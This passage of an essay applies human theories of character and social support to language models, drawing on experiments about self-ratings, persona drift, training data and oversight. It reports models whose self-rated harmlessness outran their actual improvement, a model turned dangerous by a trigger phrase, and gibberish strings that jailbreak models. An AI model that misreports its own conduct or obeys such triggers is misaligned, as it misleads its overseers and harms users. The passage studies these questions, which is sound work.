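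However, the models' self-ratings improved more than their behavior did. In the trivia models, average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.71 after the bad training to 0.43 after the good training, while self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the worst of ten answers to each harmful prompt. Still, relying on the self-ratings would have made the repair seem more complete than it was.

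A further result is harder to explain by a general theory of AI assistants. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options. The model could then report the weights quite accurately without seeing its own choices. Because the weights were random, it could not have learned them from reading about AI. Models may therefore be able to report a narrow or dramatic change in themselves while knowing little about how their conduct varies between situations.

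Alfano's theory requires that self-descriptions cause conduct, and none of this evidence shows that they do. In Vaugrante's experiments, training could have changed the model's character, and that change could have produced both the harmful answers and the bad self-ratings. Blandfort and Pawar found that training models on records of their own conduct changed the conduct, but any further training might do that.

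Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of internal activity that control character traits, and a more direct test could use these patterns. Researchers would tell a model that it is honest, find the activity that accompanies its belief about itself, and block only that activity. If the model still lied less, the belief was not needed for the effect. Activity that concerns the model itself would be hard to isolate, because models seem to represent the Assistant with much the same patterns they use for other characters.

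### Could a model live up to someone's hope?

In McGeer's example, a mother trusts her son with the house even though he let her down last time. A similar test for a model would begin with a false figure it has already given. The user could then tell the model either that it is honest, or that it got the last figure wrong and she is trusting it with the next report anyway. By the reasoning in the car dealer example, a reminder of the lie should make another lie more probable. If the second message instead led to more honest reports than the first, that would resemble the effect McGeer attributes to hope.

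But pretraining text is full of people who reform after someone gives them a second chance. A model might also improve merely by continuing that familiar story, so the effect of hope is even harder to separate from the simple explanation than the effect of esteem. It would help to see whether the improvement lasts. The son can still hold his new idea of himself the following weekend, whereas the model's improvement would normally end with the conversation.

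Training is a closer parallel, since its effects persist. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for an AI, which post-training then brings out. Like the mother's hope, the constitution describes someone the model might become. Anthropic has also published it, so there is no hidden motive of the kind that spoils esteem. But the son can compare his mother's picture of him with what he cares about and decide to accept it. It is unclear whether anything similar happens when training adjusts a model's parameters.

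### Which supports are part of a model's character?

Alfano and Skorburg's feedback test is whether influence runs continuously and about equally in both directions. It is easier to apply to a model because it doesn't depend on what the model believes or wants.

By this test, a system prompt is clearly not part of the model's character, because it affects every answer without being changed by any of them. A company may rewrite the prompt after seeing bad answers, as xAI did, but that is an occasional correction by someone else. A model that is honest only because of its prompt therefore has embedded character at most.

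Whether a user and a model influence each other in a conversation depends on what "the model" means. Nothing a user types changes the trained network. But if the model is the character in this particular conversation, the influence is mutual, since each answer shapes the user's next message, which shapes the next answer. Of these supports, this one comes closest to extended character, and a companion app that remembers months of conversation would come closer than a ten-minute chat. Mutual influence doesn't guarantee good conduct, though. In the persona drift experiments, a simulated user and Qwen led each other to claim that Qwen was a new kind of mind.

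Each generation of models also influences the next. People publish conversations with a model, along with complaints and research about it, and some of this text enters its successor's training data. Marks and colleagues think the accumulating text may be building a general idea of what an AI assistant is like. As a small example, RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* reports that in late 2025, Claude models began describing a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced, because its name had leaked into training data.

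This loop resembles the one Alfano and Skorburg describe for stereotypes, in which a student's marks seem to confirm what people already expected. Both are cases of embedded character because the influence is unequal. One model's conduct is usually a small part of everything written about AI, though a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could make the influence less unequal. Even then, the effects would help or harm a successor rather than the model itself, whereas Ashley and Azim change each other.

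### Can developers give models steadier support than people get?

A hopeful reader might think the human explanations carry over to language models. People lose social support when they emigrate or change jobs, but a company can start every conversation with the same prompt and train the same description of good character into every copy of a model. Unlike a parent, it can also test a support in thousands of simulated conversations before relying on it.

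The best reply is that one company controls all these supports, so a model's prompt, training and monitoring may all reflect the same judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that a man's wife, colleagues and oldest friend would each fail to stop him from doing something wrong 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But if the company's judgement is wrong 10% of the time, the model's three supports can fail together 10% of the time, and in every copy of the model at once.

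Developers can probably make support steadier. For the support to be good as well, people outside the company would need to be able to see what it consists of and object to it, much as honest colleagues did at Ruth's first firm.

### Will values learned from people fail without people's support?

More worryingly, a model may have learned from its training text a morality that people maintain only with support, and it may lack that support while it works. Someone may also have altered the support it does have, or other agents may press it to misbehave.

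Persona selection makes this worry more specific, because a model that plays a decent person may also reproduce that person's lapses when she is rushed, insulted or surrounded by colleagues who see nothing wrong. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Panic doesn't help a player win, so it more likely came from the human character than from the training.

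The best reply is that the training text contains people's standards as well as their conduct. The firm character Aristotle described may be rare in life, but novels, sermons and biographies often portray it, and a model can learn from those portrayals. Developers can also write suitable characters that the text lacks. Marks and colleagues recommend this for traits that few fictional characters have, such as comfort with being switched off. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI were an early attempt, and their effects were much smaller in OpenAI's larger model.

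If the worry is right, models should fail mainly where people fail. Some do. Qwen, for example, followed moral rules less often after reading about an unpleasant drunk. But the model that became dangerous when someone mentioned a fishing trip wasn't copying any ordinary human weakness. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, which Marks and colleagues compare to getting a story's author drunk. No such string would have persuaded Ruth to sign a false statement, so developers can't rely on experience with people to predict every situation in which a model will behave badly.
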